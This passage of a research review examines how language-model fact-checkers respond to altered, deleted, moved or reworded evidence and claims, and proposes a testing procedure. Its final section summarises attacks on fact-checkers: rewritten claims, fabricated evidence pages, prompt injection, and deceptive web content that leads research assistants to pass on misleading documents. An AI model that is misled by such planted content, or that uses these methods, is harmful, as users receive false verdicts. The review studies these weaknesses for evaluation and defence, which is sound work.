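Shah treats these drops as failures, but some may be correct responses to different evidence. If an article says that a vaccine contains no shark products and someone changes "no" to "many", a verifier that relies on the article should change its verdict, but the scoring still counts only the original verdict as correct. Two language models also graded the verifiers' explanations, partly on how well they used the evidence supplied. One of them gave Llama's English explanations 19 out of 25 with the original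 evidence and 15.5 with the most heavily altered evidence, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy. Shah suspects that these grades understate the damage, but they would also make sense if Llama was often following the altered text.

None of the claims in these languages is labelled "supported", so a verifier that always answers "refuted" would score well. The scoring is also unclear. According to the paper, only refuted claims counted, but every percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 190, and only 109 of the German claims are refuted. Shah doesn't report results with the verdict sentences left in, so the study cannot show how much those sentences help.

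The mix of verdicts differs across the four languages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of language. Machine translation gives a better comparison because it starts from the same claims. The table shows accuracy with undamaged evidence.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
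| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Llama's accuracy rose by 39 points on the Greek claims and 33 points on the Romanian ones after translation into English, even though translation should not change the correct verdict. Its verdicts therefore depended heavily on language. Some of the gain could come from Llama being more likely to answer "refuted" in English, rather than from better use of the evidence.

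### Where the evidence appears in the prompt

Moving a passage within a prompt tests the effect of presentation without any risk of changing the passage's meaning, because its wording stays the same. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the annotated evidence for each claim, surrounded by text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They placed the evidence at 11 positions, from the beginning of the text to the end, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens (word pieces). The claims came from HoVer, ClimateFEVER and FEVEROUS (a successor to FEVER), and each was either supported or refuted.

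Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end. The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS for two of the models. The ranges give the lowest and highest results across the four prompt lengths.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 62% | 64% |
| Claim and evidence, no other text | 82% | 82% |
| Evidence at the beginning | 69–75% | 80–84% |
| Evidence in the middle | 52–63% | 76–83% |
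| Evidence at the end | 67–76% | 70–81% |

The smaller model gained almost nothing from evidence in the middle of the prompt. At worst, it scored 52%, about the same as guessing and ten points below its score with no evidence. The larger and newer Qwen3 lost much less accuracy when the evidence was in the middle, and it scored lowest when the evidence was at the end. Longer prompts usually reduced accuracy, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, which the researchers could not fully explain.

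An article about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but the passages around the evidence in a real fact-checker usually concern the claim's subject, so they may distract the verifier more. However, a system that gives the verifier only a few short passages may never reach these prompt lengths. Putting the highest-ranked passages first is an easy precaution, but it helps only if the re-ranker has ranked the useful ones highly.

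### Verdicts that outlast their evidence

A verifier may also keep its verdict after someone removes the evidence it cited. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this repeatedly:

1. The verifier reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers delete those sentences.
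3. The verifier judges the claim again and cites new sentences, which the researchers also delete.
4. They continue until they have deleted evidence four times.

They used only supported and refuted claims. Once the evidence is gone, the verifier should answer "not enough information", which the scoring counts as wrong. Falling accuracy is therefore a good sign. The main measure is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion:

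immediate sensitivity = 1 − a1 / a0

Here a0 is accuracy with all the sentences and a1 is accuracy after the first deletion. GPT-4o mini scored 87.2% on FEVER claims and had an immediate sensitivity of 54.9%, so its accuracy after the first deletion was 87.2% × (1 − 0.549), or about 39%. The other figures below are calculated from the reported scores in the same way.

| Verifier, on FEVER | All sentences | After first deletion | After fourth deletion |
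|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that models used without extra training rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence. After the first deletion, Gemini still gave the original correct verdict for about 20% of claims, but after the fourth it did so for only 1%. Deleting more sentences would not remove stored knowledge. Gemini may instead have relied on other sentences that supported the same verdict, until these were deleted too. The researchers acknowledge that such redundant evidence may remain in the text.

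Llama's 27% accuracy on FEVER after four deletions is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy fell to about 6% on SciFact's biomedical claims, possibly because its training data covered the popular subjects in FEVER better. But SciFact's evidence comes from short abstracts, so redundant evidence may also have run out sooner.

Ordinary training raised Llama's accuracy to 96%. The most worrying result was that the trained model's accuracy was still 86% however much of the cited evidence the researchers removed. The training data contained no claims labelled "not enough information", which explains why the model kept choosing between "supported" and "refuted", but not why it usually chose correctly. The wording of the claims could explain much of this accuracy, since BART had scored 79% on FEVER's two-verdict task when given only the claims.

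The last version in the table was also trained to answer "not enough information" when the evidence for a training claim was removed. This behaviour carried over to other datasets, with an immediate sensitivity of at least 92% on all three. However, its accuracy on Climate-FEVER was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. Some of the ordinarily trained model's extra points may have come from correct guesses that the evidence didn't justify. The last version may also have learned to abstain whenever no remaining sentence closely resembles the claim, which would itself be a shortcut.

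### Telling the explanations apart

An unchanged verdict can mean that other sentences still justify it, that the model is using stored knowledge, or that the model ignores the evidence and relies on something else, such as the wording of the claim. Stored knowledge may fill in for missing evidence or override evidence that is present.

A series of changes stronger than deleting the cited sentence can distinguish these cases, although that deletion alone cannot. Suppose the claim is "Viti Levu is the largest island in Fiji" and several sentences support it. The table shows the verdict to expect under each explanation.

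| Change to the evidence | Other sentences suffice | Stored knowledge fills the gap | Stored knowledge overrides evidence | Evidence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cited sentence | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Delete every sentence that settles the claim | Not enough information | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Make all those sentences name Vanua Levu instead | Refuted | Refuted | Supported | Supported |
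| Make the same change, with invented names in both claim and evidence | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Supported |

Invented names prevent the model from using stored facts about the islands. They may also make it more cautious, so the test needs a version with invented names and the original fact. The verdict for that version should still be "supported".

Deng and colleagues' procedure falls between the first and second rows, since it deletes only what the model cites. Shah's altered details are closest to the third row, but they affect only some of the sentences, and nobody established the correct verdict for the new text. For both the second and third rows, people must identify every sentence that settles the claim and then judge the edited evidence without using outside knowledge, as Atanasova and colleagues' annotators did. This is practical for a short article but much harder when the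 verifier receives passages from across the web.

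## How to test whether a fact-checker is steered by wording

A fact-checker's user controls only the wording of the claim, which affects both the passages the retriever finds and the text the verifier reads. *Out of Style* (2025) tested question-answering systems with the same two-part design. When questions were less formal, a measure of how well the top five results covered the relevant passages fell by up to 40% in relative terms. The retrieval systems were also more sensitive to style changes than language models answering on their own, so testing only the verifier would miss part of the effect.

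### Four combinations of claim and evidence

Let c be a claim and c′ a paraphrase of it. Let r(c) be the passages the verifier receives when the system searches with c, and let v(c, e) be the verdict on claim c given evidence e. The two wordings and two sets of passages give four combinations.

| Condition | Verdict | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | v(c, r(c)) | Nothing |
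| Full paraphrase | v(c′, r(c′)) | The claim's wording and the evidence |
| Evidence frozen | v(c′, r(c)) | Only the claim's wording |
| Evidence swapped | v(c, r(c′)) | Only the evidence |

Running the whole system on the paraphrased claim shows what a user would see. Apart from random noise, if the verdict changes when the claim is reworded but the evidence stays fixed, the change must come from how the verifier processes the new wording. If the verdict changes when only the evidence is swapped, the change must come from the different passages.

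Suppose a system labels "Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu" as supported, but answers "not enough information" when the claim uses "biggest land mass" instead of "largest island". If the verdict stays "supported" when the verifier keeps the original evidence, and becomes "not enough information" when it gets the passages retrieved for the reworded claim, then the rewording changed the verdict by changing the search results. The verifier may still be right, because the new passages may not include anything about the island's size. Someone has to read them to decide whether the search or the verifier is at fault.

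The closest precedent for testing the retriever and the language model separately comes from question answering. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) changed questions in five ways, for example by adding redundant detail or typing errors. They measured the effect on the retriever alone, the language model alone, and the whole system, then correlated the changes in each part with the changes in the final answers.

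For one system answering real search queries, the final answers correlated more strongly with the retriever (0.27 to 0.40) than with the language model given only correct passages (0.03 to 0.15). When the same system answered biomedical questions with redundant detail, the correlation was 0.05 for the retriever and 0.35 for the model. A result for one collection or one kind of rewording may therefore not hold for another. These correlations are weak and don't show how many answers changed because of each part, but swapping the inputs does.

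### The steps

1. Freeze the collection of documents, the models, their instructions and their settings.
2. Write paraphrases of each claim at set levels of word overlap.
3. Have people check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning.
4. Write edits that change a fact but keep most of the words.
5. Run the four conditions, and run the original again with identical inputs to measure noise.
6. Record the evidence and the verdict every time.
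7. Count the flips and compare how many verdicts are correct before and after rewording.

This procedure combines published methods with added steps and is not an established standard. Published studies have held the evidence fixed, checked paraphrases with human raters and repeated identical runs. The added steps are swapping the evidence, subtracting noise and dividing flips between the retriever and the verifier. The example further down uses invented numbers, so it can't validate these steps.

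### Fixed evidence and crossed conditions in two studies

If two systems search separately, their verdicts may differ because they found different passages or because they interpreted the passages differently. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* by giving every method the same passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each set, usually of eight passages, mixed the annotators' evidence with question-answer pairs written for other claims on related topics. 105 claims were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence, so always giving the same verdict would score at most 35%.

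They compared three ways of applying more computation to a claim: using a larger model, asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict, and dividing the work among several roles. In the last method, called the Tribunal, two roles quote passages that support or refute the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains.

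In a second condition, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. A careful system should then rarely reach a verdict on the claim.

| Method | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Claims decided without the annotators' evidence, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 43 |
| One verifier, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 21 |
| The 9-billion verifier asked five times | 196 | Not tested |
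| Tribunal, 9 billion in every role | 164 | 38 |
| Tribunal, 9 billion with a 27-billion auditor | 153 | 25 |

The larger verifier was right slightly more often when it decided (81% against 75%), but it answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming them. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one declined to decide because the names were missing. Both models were given the same passages, so the search cannot explain the difference. The instructions might explain it, because the researchers had developed them with the smaller model.

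With the evidence removed, the Tribunal with the smaller auditor based one verdict on a matching number. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the remaining passages named a prank website called React 365. The Tribunal treated this as proof that the claim was false, although the passage was about an unrelated news story. Most verdicts in this condition still matched the correct label, so stored knowledge or a useful leftover passage probably explains many of them.

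The study also shows the value of changing one component at a time. Tribunals with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. Tribunals with the same proposing model but auditors of different sizes ended the same way on only 72% to 75%.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) crossed two kinds of input in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Their dataset, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 Japanese claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on social media. Three annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages. The researchers then tested six models on the 1,738 claims with a usable verdict.

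The experiment combined four evidence conditions with three amounts of surrounding text. Models received either no evidence, the passage that decided the verdict, a longer extract from the same page, or short extracts from up to ten pages. When annotators had cited a page, its extract always included the deciding passage. For surrounding text, models received either nothing, a reference date, or the date with the original question and the whole answer that the claim came from. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the models, in per cent.

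| Input | Llama-3.1-Swallow 8B | LLM-jp-4 8B | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no evidence | 44.4 | 48.5 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| Claim, deciding passage | 69.1 | 75.2 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Claim, longer extract | 56.9 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Claim, up to ten pages | 45.8 | 62.4 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Claim, date, question and answer, deciding passage | 35.0 | 37.0 | 71.4 | 75.0 |

All six models scored within 8 points of one another when given only the deciding passage, but the spread was 25 points when they were given up to ten pages. A test that supplies only ideal evidence would therefore rate these models as similar, although some are much worse at picking out the useful page.

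A test that rewords the claim should keep all the other text in the prompt the same, because that text can also change the verdict. The last row uses the same claims and evidence as the second row but adds the question and answer to the prompt. With this addition, LLM-jp-4's score fell by half, and it labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. The two commercial models changed much less.

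Neither study reworded claims or repeated the search with new wording, so neither measures how much wording affects a whole system. They contribute a method of changing one input while keeping another fixed.

### Paraphrases at set levels of overlap

If all the paraphrases are mild, a system that depends on exact words may still pass. Writing several versions with decreasing word overlap shows where the verdict starts to change. For the claim "Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu", three versions could be:

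| Paraphrase | Content words also in the original |
|---|---|
| Fiji's biggest island is Viti Levu | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| The biggest land mass in Fiji is Viti Levu | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Viti Levu exceeds every other land mass in the Fijian archipelago in area | 2 of 8 (25%) |

All three keep the island's name, because changing it would test whether the system recognises aliases. None adds a negation, which would introduce a second cue.

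A paraphrase's overlap with the evidence also matters because retrievers often favour literal matches. The third paraphrase shares all eight of its content words with the passage "No land mass in the Fijian archipelago exceeds Viti Levu in area". It could easily retrieve that passage when the original claim would not, and so improve the verdict. Recording both overlaps helps explain verdict flips in either direction.

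The further a paraphrase moves from the original words, the easier it is to change the meaning by accident. *SUCEA* (2025), a study of claims that are hard to check, contains an example about the novel *Sister Carrie*. The evidence is that critics faulted the book for never mentioning God's name, but the claim is that they faulted it for "taking the Lord's title in vain". The paper calls the claim a paraphrase of the evidence, though taking a name in vain means misusing it, not leaving it out.

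Rewording a claim to change its style can also change its meaning. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) restated 191,817 claims in five styles and used a language model to check whether each version still made the same main assertion. The pass rate was 96.1% for sensational versions but 80.8% for versions that appealed to consensus, probably because "most experts agree that X" is a claim about experts as well as about X. The check also allowed restated claims to add supporting information, which would be too lenient for testing a fact-checker because the added information might be false.

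### Checking the meaning with people

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, gave their raters a test for doubtful cases. If any possible evidence could support one version of a claim but not the other, the meaning has changed. So "20% better" and "about 20% better" are different claims, because a result of 20.4% might support only the second.

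Four researchers applied the guidelines to 282 rewritten claims and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of their judgements. They agreed on most items but often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. One rater reported a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.25, partly because most items had the same label, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.71.

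If 18% of the paraphrases in a test change the claim's meaning, even a perfect fact-checker could flip its verdict on many of them. At least two raters should judge each paraphrase without seeing the system's verdicts, and the test should exclude any paraphrase that any rater thinks changes the meaning. This will discard some good paraphrases, probably more of them at low overlap, so the results should state how many remain at each level of overlap.

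Fact-changing edits, such as replacing "Viti Levu" with "Vanua Levu", provide the sensitivity test and need the same care.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three annotators audited 100 pieces of evidence that researchers had edited with GPT-4o to change the facts. The majority agreed with the intended label for 88% of them. If the other 12% had stayed in the test with the wrong labels, even a perfect verifier would have scored about 88%. In a test of a whole system, editing claims is usually easier than editing evidence, because the collection may contain other documents that still state the original fact.

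### Measuring noise and keeping records

A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, so some verdicts that change after a paraphrase would have changed anyway. Running the original claims twice measures how often verdicts change without any rewording.

Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but mainly for claims on which the system is fairly consistent. If a model answers "supported" 90% of the time and "refuted" otherwise, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, while two majority votes of five runs each will disagree less than 2% of the time. With a 60-40 split, the figures are 48% and 43%, so voting hardly helps. The test should run the system as its users do. If users see only a single run's result, comparing majority verdicts would hide some of the instability they experience.

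Wu and colleagues used repeated runs to detect effects that would not show in the verdicts alone. They tested 11 open models on 788 scientific claims, pairing each claim with one table or figure that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. They reworded the claims, kept the evidence fixed and ran each model ten times on every item. Rewording changed the majority verdict in 2.4% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of rewording, but accuracy mostly stayed about the same.

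When the rewording made claims more cautious, however, all 11 models answered "supported" more often, even with the refuting evidence, where the increase ranged from about 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of this increase may be reasonable, because a cautious claim is easier to support, but it remained when the researchers excluded rewrites that hedged a number or comparison and rechecked one model. The models usually gave nearly the same answer in all ten runs, so the small shift rarely changed the majority answer. The totals presumably overstate how many changes rewording caused, because some majorities could also change if the original claims were rerun, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often that would happen.

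Exact repetition can also underestimate the noise. With the model's randomness turned off, the same input will usually produce the same output, even if a trivial change to the input would reverse it. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their models this way and then changed only the order of the passages. The smaller model gave the same verdict in all five readings for 200 of the 300 claims. For 8% of claims, either the majority verdict or the single reading was correct, but not both.

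Paraphrasing a claim usually changes both the content and the order of the retrieved passages, so shuffling r(c), the passages retrieved for the original claim, is a useful extra control. If shuffling alone flips almost as many verdicts as swapping the evidence, the verdicts probably depend more on the order of the passages than on their content.

Testers need good records to explain why verdicts flipped. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) repeats identical configurations to measure stability, and divides wrong answers into failures of retrieval, packing (how the system fits passages into the prompt) and generation. A similar analysis of a fact-checker requires records of the search queries, the ranked results, the exact passages in the prompt and their order, and the verdict. Without the prompt, a tester could blame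 the retriever for missing a passage that it found but a later step removed.

### An invented example with 400 claims

Suppose a system checks 400 claims against a frozen collection, and each claim has one approved paraphrase. Each row in the table compares a second set of verdicts with those from the first run on the original claims.

| Second run | Flips, of 400 | Flip rate | Above noise |
|---|---|---|---|
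| Identical inputs | 16 | 4% | |
| Full paraphrase | 56 | 14% | 10 points |
| Evidence frozen | 24 | 6% | 2 points |
| Evidence swapped | 48 | 12% | 8 points |

Subtracting the 4% noise leaves about 10 percentage points of flips caused by rewording. About 2 of those points come from how the verifier reads the claim and 8 from the change in evidence, so the developers should look at the search first. They could check the records for the 48 flips with swapped evidence to see whether the deciding passage had disappeared, had moved, or was still there beside different passages.

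The subtraction is only approximate, because a random flip can cancel one caused by the rewording. If there are two possible verdicts and noise is independent of rewording, the corrected rate is

(observed rate − noise rate) / (1 − 2 × noise rate)

This gives 0.10 / 0.92, or 10.9%, instead of 10%. But noise and rewording tend to affect the same borderline claims, so the more complicated formula isn't necessarily more accurate.

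The flip rate doesn't show whether the verdicts got worse. Suppose that of the 56 verdicts that flipped with the full paraphrase, 36 went from right to wrong, 14 from wrong to right, and 6 from one wrong verdict to another. The system then has 22 fewer correct verdicts, so its accuracy falls by 22 / 400, or 5.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether a drop like this could easily be due to chance. It uses only the claims whose correctness changed:

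(36 − 14)² / (36 + 14) = 484 / 50 = 9.68

If paraphrasing were equally likely to help or harm, about 25 of those 50 claims would change in each direction. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 9.68 or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

If the 50 changes had been split evenly, accuracy would have stayed the same and the statistic would have been zero. But the system would still have given a different verdict on one claim in seven after a rewording that kept the meaning. That is a fault for users, so both the flip rate and the change in accuracy are worth reporting.

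The test should include claims the system originally got wrong. If it includes only claims the system got right, every changed verdict will go from right to wrong, and random noise alone will look like damage.

### When the two parts do not add up

In the example, the two parts add up to the total (2 + 8 = 10), but in real results they often won't. If a claim's verdict flips when the tester changes only the wording, and also when the tester changes only the evidence, the claim counts in both parts but only once in the full paraphrase, so the parts will add up to more than the total. They will add up to less if a verifier can handle unfamiliar wording or weaker evidence, but not both together.

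The parts can also be large even when the total is zero. The crude verifier from the earlier Fiji example, which has an 80% threshold for word overlap, illustrates this. The original claim retrieves "Viti Levu is the largest island in Fiji", and the paraphrase with 25% overlap retrieves "No land mass in the Fijian archipelago exceeds Viti Levu in area".

| | Evidence found by the original | Evidence found by the paraphrase |
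|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 5 of 5 words: supported | 2 of 5 words: refuted |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 8 words: refuted | 8 of 8 words: supported |

The full paraphrase causes no flip because the evidence retrieved for each claim shares that claim's wording, but both crossed conditions do cause a flip. A tester who ran only the full paraphrase would wrongly conclude that wording doesn't affect this verifier, which only counts matching words. A verifier that flips often in the crossed conditions but rarely in the full paraphrase may therefore be relying on word overlap between claim and evidence.

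Changes in accuracy are easier to divide than flips. Suppose accuracy in the example is 78% for the originals, 77% with the evidence frozen, 74% with the evidence swapped and 72.5% for the full paraphrase. Changing only the wording lowers accuracy by 1 point, and changing only the evidence lowers it by 4. The full paraphrase lowers it by 5.5 points, so the remaining 0.5 comes from changing both together, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

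There is no single correct way to assign that half point to the verifier or the retriever. One option is to average each change's effect over the two possible orders. Changing the wording lowers the score by 1 point if it happens first and 1.5 if it happens second, for an average of 1.25. The average for the evidence is 4.25, and the two averages always add up to the total drop. When the interaction is large, it is better to report it separately, because averaging hides the kind of behaviour that the crude verifier shows.

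### Live search and closed systems

Live web search results can change between runs, so if the paraphrases are run a week after the originals, some flips may come from new pages. Running the original, the paraphrase, and then the original again in quick succession gives a fairer measure of noise. It is also best to save the text of every page so the frozen and swapped conditions can use exactly what the system received.

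Niwa and colleagues took several of these precautions. Because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, they recorded the date they collected the evidence and, in most tests, told the models to judge claims as of that date. They accepted pages only from a fixed list of web domains and excluded two fact-checking sites that might reveal the verdict. However, their public release contains web addresses and the passages that annotators quoted, not the full pages. Anyone repeating the tests with longer extracts will have to download the pages again, and some may have changed.

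Live search also affects the noise calculation. Repeated runs of the whole system include variation from both the search and the verifier, while repeated runs of v(c, r(c)) with saved passages include only variation from the verifier. The tester should subtract the whole-system variation from the full-paraphrase rate and the verifier-only variation from the frozen-evidence rate. The control for the swapped-evidence rate is to search again with the original claim and give the verifier the passages from that search.

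Agents are also harder to test because the model that gives the verdict may have written the search queries and may still have its search notes in its prompt. To keep the evidence fixed, the tester can start a new session containing only the claim and the saved passages. This changes the system slightly, so the tester also needs to run the original claims in the same kind of session as a baseline.

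With a closed commercial system, a tester can usually run only the full paraphrase and the repetition. These can show whether rewording changes verdicts more often than chance does, but not whether the retriever or the verifier is responsible. If the system cites sources, a verdict that flips while the citations stay the same suggests the verifier is responsible, though the system may have used pages it didn't cite. Some products let users switch off search and paste in passages. This comes closer to freezing the evidence, but the product may use different hidden instructions in that mode. The provider can also change the model without notice, which is another reason to mix original and paraphrased claims throughout the test.

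### How many claims are enough

The number of claims needed depends on how often correctness changes between two conditions. If s is the share of claims whose correctness changes and n is the number of claims, the smallest difference in accuracy that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(s / n)

The 2.8 in the formula combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. The formula matches the figures Pavlíček and colleagues report for their 300 claims. The smallest difference they could detect was about 4.6 points when 8% of claims changed and 7.6 points when 22% changed.

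In the invented example, correctness changes on 50 of 400 claims, or 12.5%, so the test can detect a difference of about 5 points. The observed drop of 5.5 points is barely above that. Detecting a drop of 3 points would take about 1,100 claims.

The split between verifier and retriever is less certain than the total. Treating the two flip rates as independent gives rough 95% intervals of −1 to 5 points for the verifier's part and 4 to 12 points for the retriever's. This is good evidence that wording acts through the search, but the verifier's 2 points could be noise, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take around 1,900 claims. Resampling the claims many times would give better intervals, because all the conditions use the same claims and the same first run.

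Writing five paraphrases of each claim gives a more precise estimate for those claims, but it is not equivalent to testing five times as many claims, because versions of the same claim tend to succeed or fail together. Niwa and colleagues faced a similar problem because their 1,738 claims came from only 85 questions, so they resampled whole questions instead of individual claims. Evaluators who use several paraphrases per claim should likewise resample whole claims, keeping each claim's versions together.

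Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, so labelling 1,100 new claims at that price would cost about $8,000. Measuring the flip rate, or how often a paraphrase changes the verdict, requires paraphrases that people have checked but no labels. A developer could therefore measure the flip rate on a large unlabelled set and use a smaller labelled set to find out how often a flip makes a correct verdict wrong.

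## Deliberate exploitation of wording and the defences against it

A fact-checking system that treats "did not" as a sign of falsehood makes the same mistake whether or not the claim's author meant to mislead it. The mistake becomes a security weakness when someone who gains from a wrong verdict controls text that the system reads. If a social media platform uses the system to label posts, the author of a false post controls its wording and gains readers when the system labels it "supported". A seller or a government can publish web pages that the retriever may find. But if a hospital's system takes claims only from staff and searches a fixed set of journal articles, an outsider has no obvious way to feed it misleading text, even if the verifier relies on many shortcuts.

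### What an attacker controls

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 published attacks. The attacker changes or invents the claim in 38 of them, changes or adds evidence in 13, and creates new pairs of claims and evidence in the other two. Most of the claim attacks assume that the attacker cannot see inside the verifier.

The total overstates how many ways there are to exploit a shortcut, because the survey also counts tests as attacks. It includes Fever-Symmetric, the balanced set of claim-evidence pairs, and the test in which Atanasova and colleagues deleted dates and phrases to see whether verifiers notice missing evidence. Nobody gains from a wrong verdict on these tests, though they expose weaknesses that someone might exploit.

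Some of the findings would matter even without an attacker. One retriever found 90% of the relevant pages for FEVER claims, but 72.2% when the claims were rewritten in conversational language. People already write this way, so an evasive author may not need any special skill.

When researchers attacked the evidence, verifiers became less accurate as more fabricated pages were added. Claims that lacked enough real evidence were especially vulnerable, presumably because no genuine page competed with the fabricated ones. Some alterations that mislead the verifier also make a page less likely to be retrieved, which limits the attack. This protection is only partial, since Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers can rank a document that merely repeats a name above one that contains the answer.

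### False information without hidden instructions

Much security research on language models concerns prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions that a model may follow as if they came from its user. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can lie instead of giving instructions. His example is a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price later. An assistant looking for the cheapest ticket may choose that site even if the promise is false. A filter for hidden commands would not detect the lie, because the page contains no commands and a false promise can look exactly like a true one.

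Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Each model acted as a research assistant and decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. He then repeated the test, adding a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows the percentage of documents each model included. The averages are calculated from his results for all 19 models.

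| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ | 98.3 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| Average of 19 models | 88 | 39 | 15 | 5 |

The source warning helped every model more than the refutation did. This is encouraging, because references and source reliability had barely affected models' answers in earlier experiments. An explicit criticism of the source may be a much stronger cue than a publisher's name.

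Schlichtkrull concludes that fact-checking is an effective defence, but he wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so the experiment shows how well a correct fact-check works once someone has supplied it. He notes that leading automated systems correctly judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. These systems also read retrieved pages, so an attacker can try to mislead them in the same way.

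The experiment has no truthful documents, so a model that discards everything that comes with a warning would score perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B's results are consistent with that. Repeating the test with accurate documents and mistaken warnings would show whether the models were weighing the warnings or just following them.

Charity scams were the hardest to resist, with almost every attack succeeding against every model. Schlichtkrull points out that people often donate soon after a disaster, before good evidence is available online. In the survey, claims without enough evidence were vulnerable for the same reason.

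### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Chatbots did much better on propaganda that was already circulating. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the story was true, and the other assumed that it was. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

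The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, for example, all of them pointed out that the premise was wrong, since Russia had shelled it.

To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted by AI and edited by people, reports that 12 of the 180 answers failed to challenge the narrative. If about 135 answers were debunkings, roughly 33 were muddled. In one answer that NPR did not count as a debunking, Meta AI attributed a false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and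 didn't question the story until the sixth paragraph.

NPR concluded that chatbots did better than ordinary search results, which failed on 18 of 120 pages according to Abu-Fadel. But a page of search results passed if it had at least one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a user would have opened it. The failure rates of 6.7% for chatbots and 15% for search results therefore measure different things. Even if they were comparable and every result were independent, the difference would barely be statistically significant.

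The 180 answers cover only 15 narratives, so they are less informative than answers about 180 different narratives would be. Treating every answer as independent gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 81% for the debunking rate. If all the answers about a narrative succeeded or failed together, the interval would be about 53% to 97%. The appropriate width is probably somewhere between these two. The test is strong evidence that these chatbots don't simply repeat whatever propaganda they find, but 30 questions per chatbot are too few to rank chatbots that score within several points of each other.

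All 15 narratives were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. Adding surprising but true stories would fix this. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of wording. Six chatbots and 15 narratives give 90 pairs of answers in which the facts are the same and only the framing of the question differs, but the article's text doesn't report results separately for neutral and leading questions. Separate results would show whether a false assumption in the question made chatbots more likely to accept the story.

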